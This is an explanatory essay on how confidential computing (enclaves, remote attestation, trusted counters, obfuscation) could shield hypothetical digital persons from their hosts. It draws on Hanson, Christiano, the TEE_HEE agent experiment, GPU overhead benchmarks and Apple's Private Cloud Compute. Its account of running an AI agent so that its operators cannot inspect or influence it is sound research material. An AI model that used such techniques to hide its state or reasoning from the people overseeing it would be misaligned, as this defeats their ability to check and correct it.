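# Confidential computing as protection for digital persons against their hosts

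## Digital persons, their hosts and confidential computing

A digital person would be a mind that runs as software and has interests of its own. None is known to exist. No laboratory has made a working copy of a human brain, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any present AI system has experiences, or interests that could be harmed. If a digital person did exist, the computer it ran on might well belong to somebody else. Whoever owns or operates that computer is the person's host. The operator of an ordinary computer can inspect and change anything in its memory, so a host would have more power over the person than a jailer has over a prisoner.

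Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that prevent even a machine's operator from reading or altering a running program. Companies use it to protect business data on rented servers. The same techniques might also give a digital person privacy and something like bodily integrity, but this idea is newer and so far mostly speculative.

### What a digital person would be

The most written-about candidate for a digital person is the emulation, which is made by copying the working structure of a particular brain. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls it an "em" and defines it as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one human brain, with that human's mental habits and style. A review of the book on the blog Slate Star Codex describes scanning a brain at microscopic level, then using the scan to simulate it neuron by neuron.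 A good enough simulation would turn inputs into outputs exactly as the brain did. Hanson expects this to happen within the next century or so, and the first scans to destroy the brains they copy.

An AI system with interests of its own would also count as a digital person and raise the same questions about its host. Emulations of human brains are the clearer test case, because a reader who accepts that humans have interests has at least some reason to accept that a faithful working copy does too. This argument does not apply to an artificial mind with a different design.

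According to the reviewer, emulations differ from people with bodies in three ways. They have no natural body, so they can live in virtual worlds and never fall ill. They can run faster or slower than a brain, depending on how much hardware they get. Anyone with access can copy, paste and delete them like other computer data. All three are convenient when the emulated person controls how they are used. For example, the reviewer describes an emulation with small savings who retires by running at a thousandth of normal speed, paying almost nothing for hardware and experiencing about one week every twenty years. A host could impose the same schedule on someone who had not asked for it.

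A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, asked why digital people should not do without a host and control their own hardware, as biological people control their own bodies. A reply called this "plan A", but guessed that most digital people would live in tightly packed "cities" so that they could talk to one another at a reasonable speed, and that this would probably put them at the mercy of someone else's infrastructure.

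Hanson's figures show how strong the pull could be. He estimates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. If a human reaction takes about a tenth of a second, theirs would take a ten-thousandth, in which time light can travel 15 kilometres and back. Hanson also expects competition between copies to push almost all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. People that poor, living where hardware is most in demand, would mostly rent the hardware they run on.

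### What a host could do

A host with ordinary access to its own machine could read a digital person's mind, edit it, copy it, rewind it, give it false or painful experiences, deny it computing time, or delete it. These powers affect four interests a digital person would probably have: mental privacy, integrity, control over copying, and continued running.

Reading a digital person's mind violates their mental privacy. Raw memory contents are not thoughts, and a host with a complete brain state might understand very little of it. Hanson supposes that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activation, which would already be a serious intrusion. A host can also use a cruder method that needs no neuroscience: copy the person, question the copy under whatever pressure it likes, and then delete it. To keep a secret, the person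 must therefore control who may run them.

Integrity covers both the mind's own state and the inputs that reach it. Editing the mind is the obvious violation, but Hanson expects editing to stay crude for a long time because brains are complex and poorly understood, and he allows for only a limited set of useful tweaks. Feeding a mind false or painful experiences takes far less skill, since everything a digital person sees and feels arrives as data supplied by the host. Hanson's ems agree to enter occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time; a hostile host would impose such simulations without consent. Christiano proposes a virtual home in which the occupant controls every detail and decides whether and how to hear other people. The occupant can also retreat there quickly from any world running on a stranger's server. The software that stands between the mind and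 everything outside it is the home program.

Copying and rewinding both produce a running instance that the person never allowed. To rewind a mind is to return it to an earlier saved state and run it again, without its knowledge. Christiano describes an attacker who saves a snapshot, tries a billion different inputs on it, and keeps the one that draws the wanted response. Even a person who is careful in nearly every situation loses, because the attacker has to find only one in which they are careless. The victim may also have given something away in a session they no longer remember. Attackers would have many saved states to start from. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five minutes of experienced time, or 288 restorable versions of a person for each day lived.

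A host can threaten a digital person's continued running by withholding computing time or deleting the mind. Slowing a mind down need not hurt, and the person might not notice it without an outside clock, but they would fall behind on friendships, work and legal deadlines. How bad deletion is depends partly on what survives. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a copy made for a short task as a stretch of life they choose not to remember, rather than as death. This view assumes that the original survives and that the copy agreed to the arrangement. Neither is true when a host deletes someone's only instance to free disk space.

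### "Lena" and mind-theft

Much of the worry comes from fiction. "Lena", a short story by the British programmer and author Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan that a computer could run. The man who gave the scan loses the legal right to control how others use it, and users copy the file everywhere and put it to work. Each copy wakes in the same saved moment, does its tasks and stops. The article's dry tone is central to the story because it shows that copying, rewinding and deletion have become routine operations on a useful file, which nobody needs to be a sadist to perform. Christiano refers readers to "Lena" in the opening lines of his essay, where he says that being a digital person "could be scary".

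Hanson reaches a similar fear through economics. Some ems in his scenario let anyone copy and run them, but most dread what he calls mind-theft, "as a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets, and lost investments". The lost investments include training. Ems train one copy for years, then duplicate it many times to spread the cost over many workers. A thief who takes the trained copy gets the benefit of that training without paying for it, and can sell the copy in competition with the original.

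Hanson doubts that the motive for enslaving ems would be strong. He argues that em wages would be so close to the cost of hardware that owning a worker would be hardly more profitable than hiring one. The argument has some force, but at the top of his range a worker earns four times the cost of their hardware, so an owner who paid no wages would keep three-quarters of the wage as profit. Low wages also would not protect ems from a thief who wants passwords, trade secrets or a victim. Hanson expects mind-theft to provoke great moral outrage and charitable effort, which suggests that he does not expect it to be rare.

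None of this is empirical evidence. Hanson's scenario rests on stacked assumptions, and the reviewer quotes Hanson's own estimate that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent allowing for the chance that they do not. A comment under Christiano's essay calls the whole exercise "a fun cryptography problem". The sources establish only that if a mind is a file and the host has ordinary control of the machine, no technical barrier prevents the host from exercising any of the seven powers.

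### How an enclave works

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk and data on a network. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute on it, and the operating system, or whoever controls it, can then read it. Confidential computing protects data during this step too. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as a set of technologies for protecting data in transit, at rest and in use, usually with an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. An enclave is a region of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operator's software, cannot read or change.

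*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) compares confidential computing to a lockbox. The user loads a program $\Pi$ into the box, which takes an input $x$ and returns the result $\Pi(x)$. Nobody outside sees the computation. If the input and output are also secret, the user encrypts them with keys that exist only at the user's end and inside the box.

The protection starts with memory encryption. A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory chips, where the operator could read it if it were unencrypted. Hardware in the processor therefore encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

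Secrecy doesn't help if the wrong program is running, so the chip also measures the program it loads by computing a cryptographic hash, $m = H(\Pi)$, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single instruction changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same fingerprint.

Remote attestation lets someone far away check that fingerprint. In a typical version, the person checking sends the machine a fresh random number $n$. The enclave generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. The chip then signs the fingerprint, the random number and the enclave's public key together:

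$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m,\; n,\; pk_{\text{enclave}})$$

The signing key belongs to the chip, and the operator never holds it. The checker verifies the signature, compares $m$ with the fingerprint of the program they expected, and confirms that $n$ is the number they just sent, which rules out a replay of an old statement. If all three checks pass, they encrypt their secrets to the enclave's public key and send them. Singh, Cobbe and colleagues stress in *Enclaves in the Clouds* that the guarantee comes before the transfer of keys, data or code.

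A power cut would wipe the enclave's working memory, so the enclave needs a way to save its data. Sealing encrypts the saved data under a key that the chip ties to a particular device or enclave program. The host can store, copy or delete the sealed file, but a different program on the same machine cannot open it. Sealing alone does not show whether a file is the latest version, so a host can return the enclave to an earlier state by supplying an older file, unless the hardware also keeps a counter that only increases.

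Everything above depends on the chip's signature, which a checker believes because the manufacturer vouches for the chip's key. Below the enclave, each layer of start-up software verifies the next before handing over control, in what engineers call a chain of trust. The chain ends at the company that designed the processor. Knodel and colleagues add that the firms that fabricate, assemble and install the processor must also be trusted, since any of them could insert a back door. Using an enclave therefore moves the user's trust from the host to the chipmaker and its supply chain.

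A digital person's friend, or an instance of the person already running somewhere safe, might hold the mind in encrypted form. The host's machine loads an emulator and a home program into an enclave, and the chip attests to both. The friend checks that the fingerprint matches a version that people they trust have examined, then releases the key. The mind starts running inside the enclave, communicates with the outside over encrypted channels, and seals its state at intervals, so the host never holds a readable copy.

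No one has done this, and commercial use already shows one difficulty. Engineers first built enclaves for small jobs such as guarding keys. Singh and colleagues report that customers now put whole language runtimes and operating systems inside them, and that the assurances generally weaken as the protected software grows. A mind would be enormous, but most of it might be data updated by a fairly compact emulator, so the code that needs checking could stay small. Adding a rich virtual home full of other people's software would greatly increase the amount of code to check.

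### What enclaves promise, and what they leave out

Knodel and colleagues list two core goals for an enclave. Confidentiality means nobody outside the enclave can see the program's internal state or its stored data. Integrity means the enclave runs exactly the program its user loaded, and nobody can tamper with or replace it undetected. Some products add remote attestation as a third goal. Chip designers intend all of these to hold even when the machine's owner is the adversary. RAND repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but Knodel and colleagues cite a record of practical attacks, some by people with physical access to the hardware.

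The list does not include availability, the assurance that the program will keep running. Enclave designers could hardly offer it, since the host controls the power supply and decides which programs get processor time, and encryption cannot make the host keep a program running. An outage that would only inconvenience a company with a backup elsewhere could end a digital person's existence.

Confidential computing protects the four interests unevenly. Confidentiality protects mental privacy fairly directly. Integrity, in the engineers' sense, stops the host from editing the mind, but an enclave will process a painful input as faithfully as a pleasant one. Knodel and colleagues note that strict isolation generally keeps enclaves from making their own internet requests, so whatever reaches the person passes through the host first. The home program therefore has to filter inputs, and the person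 has to learn the truth about the world through encrypted conversations with known friends. Control over copying depends on which enclaves may open the sealed state and on whether anything stops old versions from running again. Confidential computing does nothing to ensure that the host keeps the person running.

### From copy protection to protecting a person

Singh and colleagues trace the principles of hardware that resists its own operator to the "Orange Book", criteria for trusted computer systems that the United States Department of Defense issued in the 1980s. Such hardware became controversial in the early 2000s, when "Trusted Computing" initiatives proposed to make personal computers enforce particular behaviour. One use was digital rights management, the technical enforcement of limits on what buyers may do with films, music and software. For example, a player program on a customer's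 computer proves to a remote server that nobody has modified it, and the server releases the key to a film. The customer can then watch the film but not copy it, which protects the vendor's content from the machine's owner. Critics objected that people were losing control of computers they had paid for, and that vendors could use the same hardware to lock in customers and exclude competitors.

Cloud computing reversed these roles. A large provider now owns the machine, and the customer who rents it needs protection. Providers advertise enclaves to cautious firms as a way to hand over sensitive work without having to trust the provider. Apple has extended the idea to AI with Private Cloud Compute. Knodel and colleagues describe how it runs a language model inside custom enclaves in Apple's data centres, deletes each user's data once it has sent the answer, and publishes its software builds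 in a tamper-proof log. The enclave protects the user from Apple, but nobody supposes that it also protects the model.

When the protected software is a digital person, the software itself has an interest in being protected. Technically, the problem is much like film encryption, since the software runs on a machine whose owner must not be able to read, alter or copy it. The digital person is therefore in a position closer to the film studio's than to the film buyer's, which is awkward for anyone who sided with buyers in the dispute over copy protection. It also matters greatly who controls the keys. If the person, or someone they trust, decides which enclaves may open the sealed state, the hardware protects the person on the person's own behalf. If the company that made the mind decides, the hardware is still copy protection, and it treats the person as the company's content. Singh and colleagues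 see a milder form of this problem in the cloud, where they conclude that enclaves benefit customers but still favour the provider's interests.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how to protect digital persons. Supporters of hardware enclaves would run them inside protected processors and trust the chipmaker instead of the host. Christiano's essay represents the view that cryptography should hide the mind from whatever machine runs it, so that its privacy does not depend on trusting any chip. Advocates of inspection want computers to stay open to outside checks, because a sealed enclave that could protect a mind could just as easily hide one being tormented. Those who favor ownership and legal protections want digital persons to own the machines they run on or hold enforceable rights against whoever does, with technical barriers playing at most a supporting role.

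## The case for hardware enclaves

The main attraction of enclaves is that chipmakers already sell most of the parts. Besides the mind itself, a digital person would need a home program and a procedure for joining the parts so that the host never holds a version of the person it can open. In an imagined example of this procedure, an emulation named Ruth lives on her sister's machine and wants to move to a commercial data centre to be nearer her colleagues. She knows nothing about the company that owns it and wants to be safe there even if the company is dishonest.

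### Moving to a rented data centre

In storage, Ruth consists of an emulator, a home program and a state, which is the data that records her mind at one moment. The two programs can be public, but the state must stay secret. Her sister's machine seals the state under a key tied to its own chip, so no other machine can open it. To move her, Ruth's home program pauses her mind, re-encrypts the state under a new key $K$, and sends the result to the data centre. The company then holds a file it cannot run, because $K$ has not left the old enclave.

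The new machine loads the emulator and the home program into an enclave and produces a signed attestation. If Ruth needed graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, two manufacturers would have to vouch for the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes hardware that sends the checker one attestation from the Intel processor about the software and another from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the chain of signatures is verified.

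Ruth's old home program keeps running while her mind is paused, and it runs the checks. It compares the measurement with the version Ruth approved, follows the signatures back to the manufacturers, and rejects a chip with outdated firmware. If any check fails, Ruth wakes up on her sister's machine and has lost only some time. A key service could also do these checks. It would be a small program that runs on computers controlled by people Ruth trusts, holds $K$, and releases it only to a machine that passes. Ruth would need such a service if her sister's machine had broken down, because no copy of her home program would be running to do the checks.

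It matters whose signature the checker relies on. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that attestation in commercial clouds replaces the chip's own evidence with trust in the cloud provider's opaque verification service. That service assures the customer that the enclave is running in the provider's guarded building, not in a laboratory where someone is attacking the chip. This helps against outside thieves but does little for Ruth, who is guarding against the provider, so her home program has to require the manufacturers' signatures. Every later step assumes that nobody can forge those signatures.

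Once the checks pass, the old home program sends $K$ to the new enclave in a message that only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave then decrypts Ruth's state, and the new home program starts before her mind does, so she wakes in a room she knows. The old home program erases its copy of her. *Secure homes for digital people* estimates that a home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of calculations a second without adding much to the cost of running a human-like mind, so the room could be comfortable. The home program could also negotiate with the host for memory and computing time, and pause Ruth when the host does not supply enough.

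From then on, messages reach Ruth only through the home program. A friend's message arrives encrypted and signed, and the program verifies the signature before Ruth decides whether to hear it. Two emulations in separate homes could have a call that felt like sitting in the same room without either one's state leaving its enclave. News from strangers is harder to check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that a trusted computer can ensure that data came from a particular website, but not that the website is accurate. Ruth could be sure she was reading the real weather service and still get a wrong forecast.

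Ruth may later want a second instance of herself to take on extra work. The company can duplicate her file, but the duplicate is useless without a key, and the home program releases one only if Ruth signs a request and another chip passes attestation. In Christiano's version, the manufacturer signs the public key of every trusted device it makes, so Ruth can tell a real chip from a software imitation that would hand her state to the host. The hardware would enforce whatever rule the home program contained, so whether Ruth alone should be able to approve copies is a separate question.

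### A counter that only rises

So far nothing stops the company from switching Ruth's enclave off and restarting it from an older sealed file. Suppose the company wants a password from her. She is careful, and would give it away in only one conversation out of 1,000. If the company restores the same state before each attempt and varies its approach, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

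$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

After 1,000 rewinds, the chance that Ruth has yielded at least once is about 63 per cent, and after 5,000 it is about 99 per cent. Being more careful would only delay this. If she yielded once in a million conversations, a million rewinds would give the company the same 63 per cent chance. At a thousand times human speed, 5,000 conversations that each felt ten minutes long to her would take only 50 minutes.

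The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the attempts are independent. Ruth may be resolved enough to refuse every similar request, and then the company would do worse than the formula predicts. The company may also learn from each failure and do better. Without rewinding, the company could still ask 5,000 times, but Ruth would remember being asked. After a few strange requests she could stop listening or warn her friends.

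Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant chip that holds a secret signing key and a counter $k$. When the host submits an input $x$, the chip signs the input together with the current number and then adds one to the counter:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{counter}}(x,\; k), \qquad k \leftarrow k + 1$$

Ruth's home program keeps its own count of inputs and accepts an input only if it carries the next number. Suppose the company saves her state just before input 500 and lets her run until the chip's counter reaches 900. It then restores the old state and asks a new question. The chip signs the question with 900, but the restored Ruth is expecting 500, so her home program rejects it. The only input with a valid signature for 500 is the one she received the first time. The company can therefore replay part of her life exactly as it happened, which gives it no new answers, but it can't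 try a different conversation.

The counter also makes secret duplicates much less useful. Two instances started from the same file would both expect input 500, and the chip signs only one input with that number. The company could give that input to both, and they would think the same thoughts in parallel, but it could not question one while the other worked. This requires the home program to treat clock readings and random numbers as inputs too, because a replay with different random numbers might turn out differently. An exact replay may still wrong Ruth, because if she spent the hour in pain, running it again might mean a second hour of pain.

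A chip like this never holds the mind, and it could sign a short hash of each input instead of the whole input, so it should be easier to examine and harden than the processor that runs Ruth. Christiano points out that a digital person could start life without this protection and add it once there was hardware they trusted. A trusted third party could also keep the count on an ordinary computer elsewhere, but every new input would then require a round trip to that computer. If that took a hundredth of a second, someone running at a thousand times human speed would wait ten seconds of their own time for each input.

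The counter makes backups much harder to use. A backup refuses new input for the same reason a rewound instance does. To bring it up to date, someone would have to feed it every signed input Ruth received after it was made. A commenter on the essay observed that after a stay with a hostile host, the host might be the only one with that record. If the counter chip broke, Ruth could not continue. Her home program would need an exception, such as one letting several friends jointly certify that her main instance was lost. A host who could deceive or bribe those friends could use the exception to rewind her.

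Christiano also describes a scheme that needs even simpler hardware, a device that holds two secrets and can reveal either one, but never both. Whoever wants to give Ruth an input must also name 100 fresh devices for the next step. Her home program runs the input and this list through a hash function to get a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the host must extract from one of the 100 devices named at the previous step. A different input would produce a different string, so to run it as well, the host would need both secrets from at least one device, which is impossible. At ten inputs a second, Ruth would need more than 86 million devices a day, though accepting input in hourly batches would reduce that to 2,400.

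### A chip with a fuse

Another commenter on Christiano's essay suggested building the limits into the emulation hardware. The manufacturer would load a person onto a chip designed to run minds and then blow a fuse, after which nothing outside the chip could write to the person's memory. The person could still learn and change, but only through the chip's rules for updating a mind.

The proposal makes it impossible to edit the person from outside, without anyone having to keep a key safe. It also prevents a host from rewinding the person on that chip, since the host cannot write an old state back into memory. The commenter acknowledged, however, that anyone who could read the memory freely could copy the person to an unprotected machine. The chip might require the person's consent before a reading, but the commenter did not see how the person could verify that the copy was going only to other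 secure hardware. Remote attestation provides that check, because the destination chip can prove what it is before it receives anything.

A blown fuse is permanent, however, so nobody could repair damaged memory from outside or correct a mistake in the emulator, even if the person asked. An enclave that accepts software updates is easier to maintain but also easier to abuse, because somebody must decide which updates it accepts.

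### TEE_HEE, an AI agent with its own passwords

No one can yet test any of this on a digital person, but one experiment tested a small part of it on an AI agent. In October 2024 members of Nous Research, an AI company, and of Teleport/Flashbots, a group that works on trusted hardware and blockchains, launched TEE_HEE. Phala, a company whose software the experiment used, gives the date as 29 October in its blog post *truth of AI Agent*. TEE_HEE was a program that posted on the social network X about every half hour and could send and receive the cryptocurrency ether. Its makers wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts. The operator of an ordinary AI account also has the password, so followers must take the operator's word for who is posting.

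The makers ran the agent in an Intel TDX enclave, which encloses a whole virtual machine, including the operating system and everything that runs on it. Software in the enclave generated the passwords for the agent's email and X accounts and the private key for its wallet, and the developers never saw them. The agent's memory database and the loop that controlled its actions also ran inside. The virtual machine had no administrator login, so an operator could stop it but not inspect or influence it.

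The attestation contained a hash of the complete virtual machine and its settings, the name of the X account, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. It also showed whether the firmware was a version known to be secure. The published program could produce a statement naming the account only after it had replaced the account's password, so the attestation linked that code to exclusive control of the account. Outsiders could read the source code, rebuild the program and compare its hash with the signed one. They needed to do this because a signature on a program nobody has read proves very little. The makers' announcement links to the code and the measurement, but has "TODO" in place of links to the packaged program and the virtual machine image.

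The enclave left several important things unprotected. The language model that composed the posts ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted elsewhere, and the makers wrote that they were trusting OpenRouter to carry out the requests faithfully. After seven days the enclave released the account credentials to the administrator, so that people could recover the account or give it to another AI. The agent also ran on a single machine, and the makers noted that they could shut it down at any time.

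TEE_HEE is therefore good evidence that an enclave can keep a program's secrets and that strangers can check the arrangement, but much weaker evidence that an enclave can protect a mind. The makers compared the agent's model, memory and control loop to its body, and its accounts to its property, and argued that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". They defended the accounts well for a week. But the model, the part of the agent most like a mind, ran on computers outside the enclave, where an operator could have read its inputs or changed its answers. A digital person would need the model to run inside the enclave too.

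Nous Research also claims that only hardware enclaves can give a program exclusive ownership of an account, because the cryptographic alternatives cannot keep and compute on private state in the way such ownership requires. Christiano's proposed home for a digital mind, which would use obfuscation to hide the mind's code from its host, would be a counterexample if it were practical to run.

### What the protection costs

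Putting the model inside an enclave used to be the hard part, because early enclaves were small and slow. Researchers have now measured the performance of large language models in newer ones. These models are the best available stand-in for a brain emulation because they also combine a very large amount of numerical data with a fairly compact program, though no one knows how closely an emulation would resemble them.

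*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel processors, comparing TDX with SGX, an older Intel design that encloses a single application. It also tested an NVIDIA H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a small and a medium-sized model, with and without protection, on one H100 rented on Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid used eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs in one machine and repeated each run on the same disks, changing only whether confidential mode was on.

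| Measured by | Model and task | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, generating text | One Intel processor, SGX | 5–6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, generating text | One Intel processor, TDX | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, generating text | Two Intel processors, TDX | 12–24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, generating text | One H100 GPU | 4–8% |
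| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, generating text | One H100 GPU with TDX | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, generating text | One H100 GPU with TDX | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), generating text | Four B200 GPUs with TDX | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, generating text | Eight B200 GPUs with TDX | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | In-house models of about 40 billion parameters, training | Eight B200 GPUs with TDX | 10–13% |

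Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, which makes their results easier to compare with the others. They also found that users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first piece of an answer, and they advise operators with similar machines to set aside 15 to 25 per cent more capacity.

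Most of the variation in slowdown comes from how much the chips have to communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode barely slowed calculation inside a GPU, but it added about 12 millionths of a second to each command from the processor to the GPU, and GPUs had to encrypt whatever they sent one another. In one synthetic test the processor sent 181 separate commands for each step of the model, and confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, the step took only 4 per cent longer. This explains how the same hardware can lose 1 per cent of its speed with well-adjusted software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. It also explains why confidential mode slows training so much, since GPUs exchange a lot of data during training.

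An emulation's overhead might be nearer the high end of the range. A brain simulation spread across many GPUs would exchange signals between them constantly, as a training run does, and if it needed several machines, Asad and Grunseid's measurements would not cover it. A company that serves a language model can also spread the fixed overhead over many users by processing their requests in batches. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested NVIDIA's H200 GPU, confirms that the overhead shrinks as batches and inputs grow. Ruth would run as a batch of one, so her overhead could not be shared this way. A fast emulation would also notice small delays. At a thousand times human speed, the extra delay on eight separate commands in a row would feel like about a tenth of a second.

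The lowest figures warrant some caution. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in confidential computing having low overhead, although NVIDIA reports similar results and their method of comparing paired runs is sound. They did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start the virtual machine. *EnclaveX* partly fills this gap, since its attestation layer did not measurably slow a model that was already running inside a confidential virtual machine. Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine loads as it starts, and they do not claim that their set-up was secure. All these experiments measure the protection's performance overhead and assume that the protection works.

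Even a loss of 25 per cent is small compared with the overhead of the cryptographic alternatives. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, at up to 10,000 times. But a small loss may still be too much for the poorest digital persons. If Hanson is right that competition would push emulations' wages close to the cost of their hardware, a worker who earned only 10 per cent more than that cost could not afford an enclave that needed 20 per cent more hardware. Such workers would be tempted to run unprotected, and a host could offer them a discount for doing so.

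### Enclaves in daily use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can offer this kind of protection to the public at large scale. Apple ran the service only on its own chips in its own data centres until June 2026, when it began extending it to Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). Apple now has much the same problem as Ruth, because it needs someone else's computer to process data that the computer's owner must not see.

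Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the arrangement. The new machines use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or careless chipmaker should not be able to defeat it. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the service, and nobody can remove entries from it without detection. A separate virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the attested keys. Users' devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish that software for inspection. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026. By July, according to Khaleej Times' *iOS 27 beta reveals new privacy feature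 for Apple Intelligence* (2026), a test version of iOS was asking users for permission before it sent a request to Google's machines.

A digital person's home program could copy much of this, especially the rule about two vendors. Apple's engineers write that they do not rely on confidential computing alone against attackers with privileged access to the machine, and they apply their inspection and access rules to the host's software as well as to the software in the enclave. Apple could get Google to cooperate with those rules, but Ruth would be one customer among thousands and would probably have to accept the host's software as it is.

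The service is also easier to protect than a person would be, because Apple promises to keep none of a user's data after answering a request. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that this promise is plausible while the system only runs finished models, but that training would retain data and probably make leaving no trace impossible. A digital person learns all the time and has to keep what they learn, so their enclave would have to save a growing private state for years, move it between machines and recognise old versions of it. Apple's service doesn't have to do any of this for its users.

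Companies have strong reasons to improve the hardware. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank measures for securing AI. Confidential computing for sensitive components came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, came eighth. The ranking reflects opinions about what people should build, and some of the researchers disclose that they work for or own shares in firms that sell AI security. Still, AI companies have very valuable weights to protect from thieves, and digital persons would benefit if those companies had already paid for most of the engineering. But the companies would have ordered the hardware to guard their own property, and a module that prevents a thief from copying a mind could also prevent the mind from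 leaving.

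## The case for cryptography in place of trusted chips

Ruth's move to the data centre was only as safe as the secret key inside a chip. The host keeps that chip in its own building and can spend years attacking it. People who prefer cryptography want her safety to depend on a hard mathematical problem instead, because owning the machine does not make the problem easier to solve.

Christiano's 2021 essay *Secure homes for digital people* is the fullest version of this idea. He called it a fun cryptography problem rather than a serious proposal, and he predicted that the method would probably stay too expensive for most digital people. The essay is still the main text for this view, and it is specific enough to show what cryptography could and could not do for a mind on a hostile machine.

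### Hiding the key inside the program

The design relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still runs but nobody can extract its secrets. Christiano uses a kind called indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to circuits, which are programs of fixed size that run once and stop. If two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and give the same output for every input, then their obfuscated versions satisfy

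$$\mathcal{O}(C_0) \approx \mathcal{O}(C_1)$$

where $\approx$ means that no feasible computation can tell which circuit an obfuscated version came from. This definition does not mention secrets, so anyone who wants to hide a key in a program has to prove separately that the key stays hidden. Christiano leaves that analysis to the reader as "an easy exercise", and adds that these are famous last words.

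Ruth runs for years, so no single circuit can contain her whole life. Christiano therefore obfuscates one step of it. Let $C$ be the circuit that advances Ruth and her home program together. At step $t$ it takes their current state $S_t$ and an input $x_t$, and produces the next state and an output:

$$(S_{t+1},\; y_t) = C(S_t,\; x_t)$$

The host receives an encrypted and signed copy of the state, $S'_t$, and an obfuscated program called the controller, which contains a secret key. The host never receives $C$ or $S_t$ in readable form. To advance Ruth by one step, it gives the controller $S'_t$ and $x_t$. The controller checks the signature on the state and stops if the signature is invalid. Otherwise it decrypts the state, runs the step, encrypts and signs the new state, and returns $S'_{t+1}$ and $y_t$ to the host.

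An enclave treats sealed state in much the same way, except that its key is in the chip. Because the key here is in the program, any computer can run the controller and Ruth doesn't need attestation. The obfuscation has to withstand someone who can take the program apart and run any piece of it, so a dishonest machine gains nothing by departing from the instructions. If the host changes one bit of Ruth's state, the signature no longer matches and she does not run. A thief who copies everything can start her, but she wakes up in her own home and can pause herself.

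Somebody still has to obfuscate a readable copy of Ruth, so she needs one trustworthy machine until that is done. She would then, in Christiano's words, "hopefully destroy" her unprotected copies. One forgotten backup would undo the protection, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford to keep many.

The home program also has to be almost free of mistakes, because an attacker can send it trillions of malicious inputs until one makes it leak Ruth's code. Christiano thinks this would be fatal with today's software engineering unless the home were extremely simple. But he expects that, in the long run, writing a secure home will be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. Someone might also persuade Ruth to hand over her own code.

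### Old states and quantum secrets

The controller doesn't stop the host from running several copies of Ruth or returning her to an earlier state. Every old state has a valid signature, and the controller has no memory of its own to record which state is the latest. Christiano concludes that no scheme on classical computers alone can prevent this, since a host can always save ordinary data and use it again.

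Ruth therefore needs something outside the host's control to keep track of time. The trusted counter would work, as would the simpler devices that reveal one of two secrets but never both. With either option, Ruth must again trust a manufacturer.

A commenter on the essay suggested using a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers extend and no one controls. Ruth's home program would regularly post her name and a hash of her state, then wait until others had added many blocks on top. If it found more posts in her name than she had allowed, it would stop. A host could show her a forged ledger, but forging many blocks takes a lot of computing power. The method limits how many different lives Ruth leads at once, but it cannot detect exact duplicates. It is also slow. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, which would feel like a week to someone running at a thousand times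 human speed.

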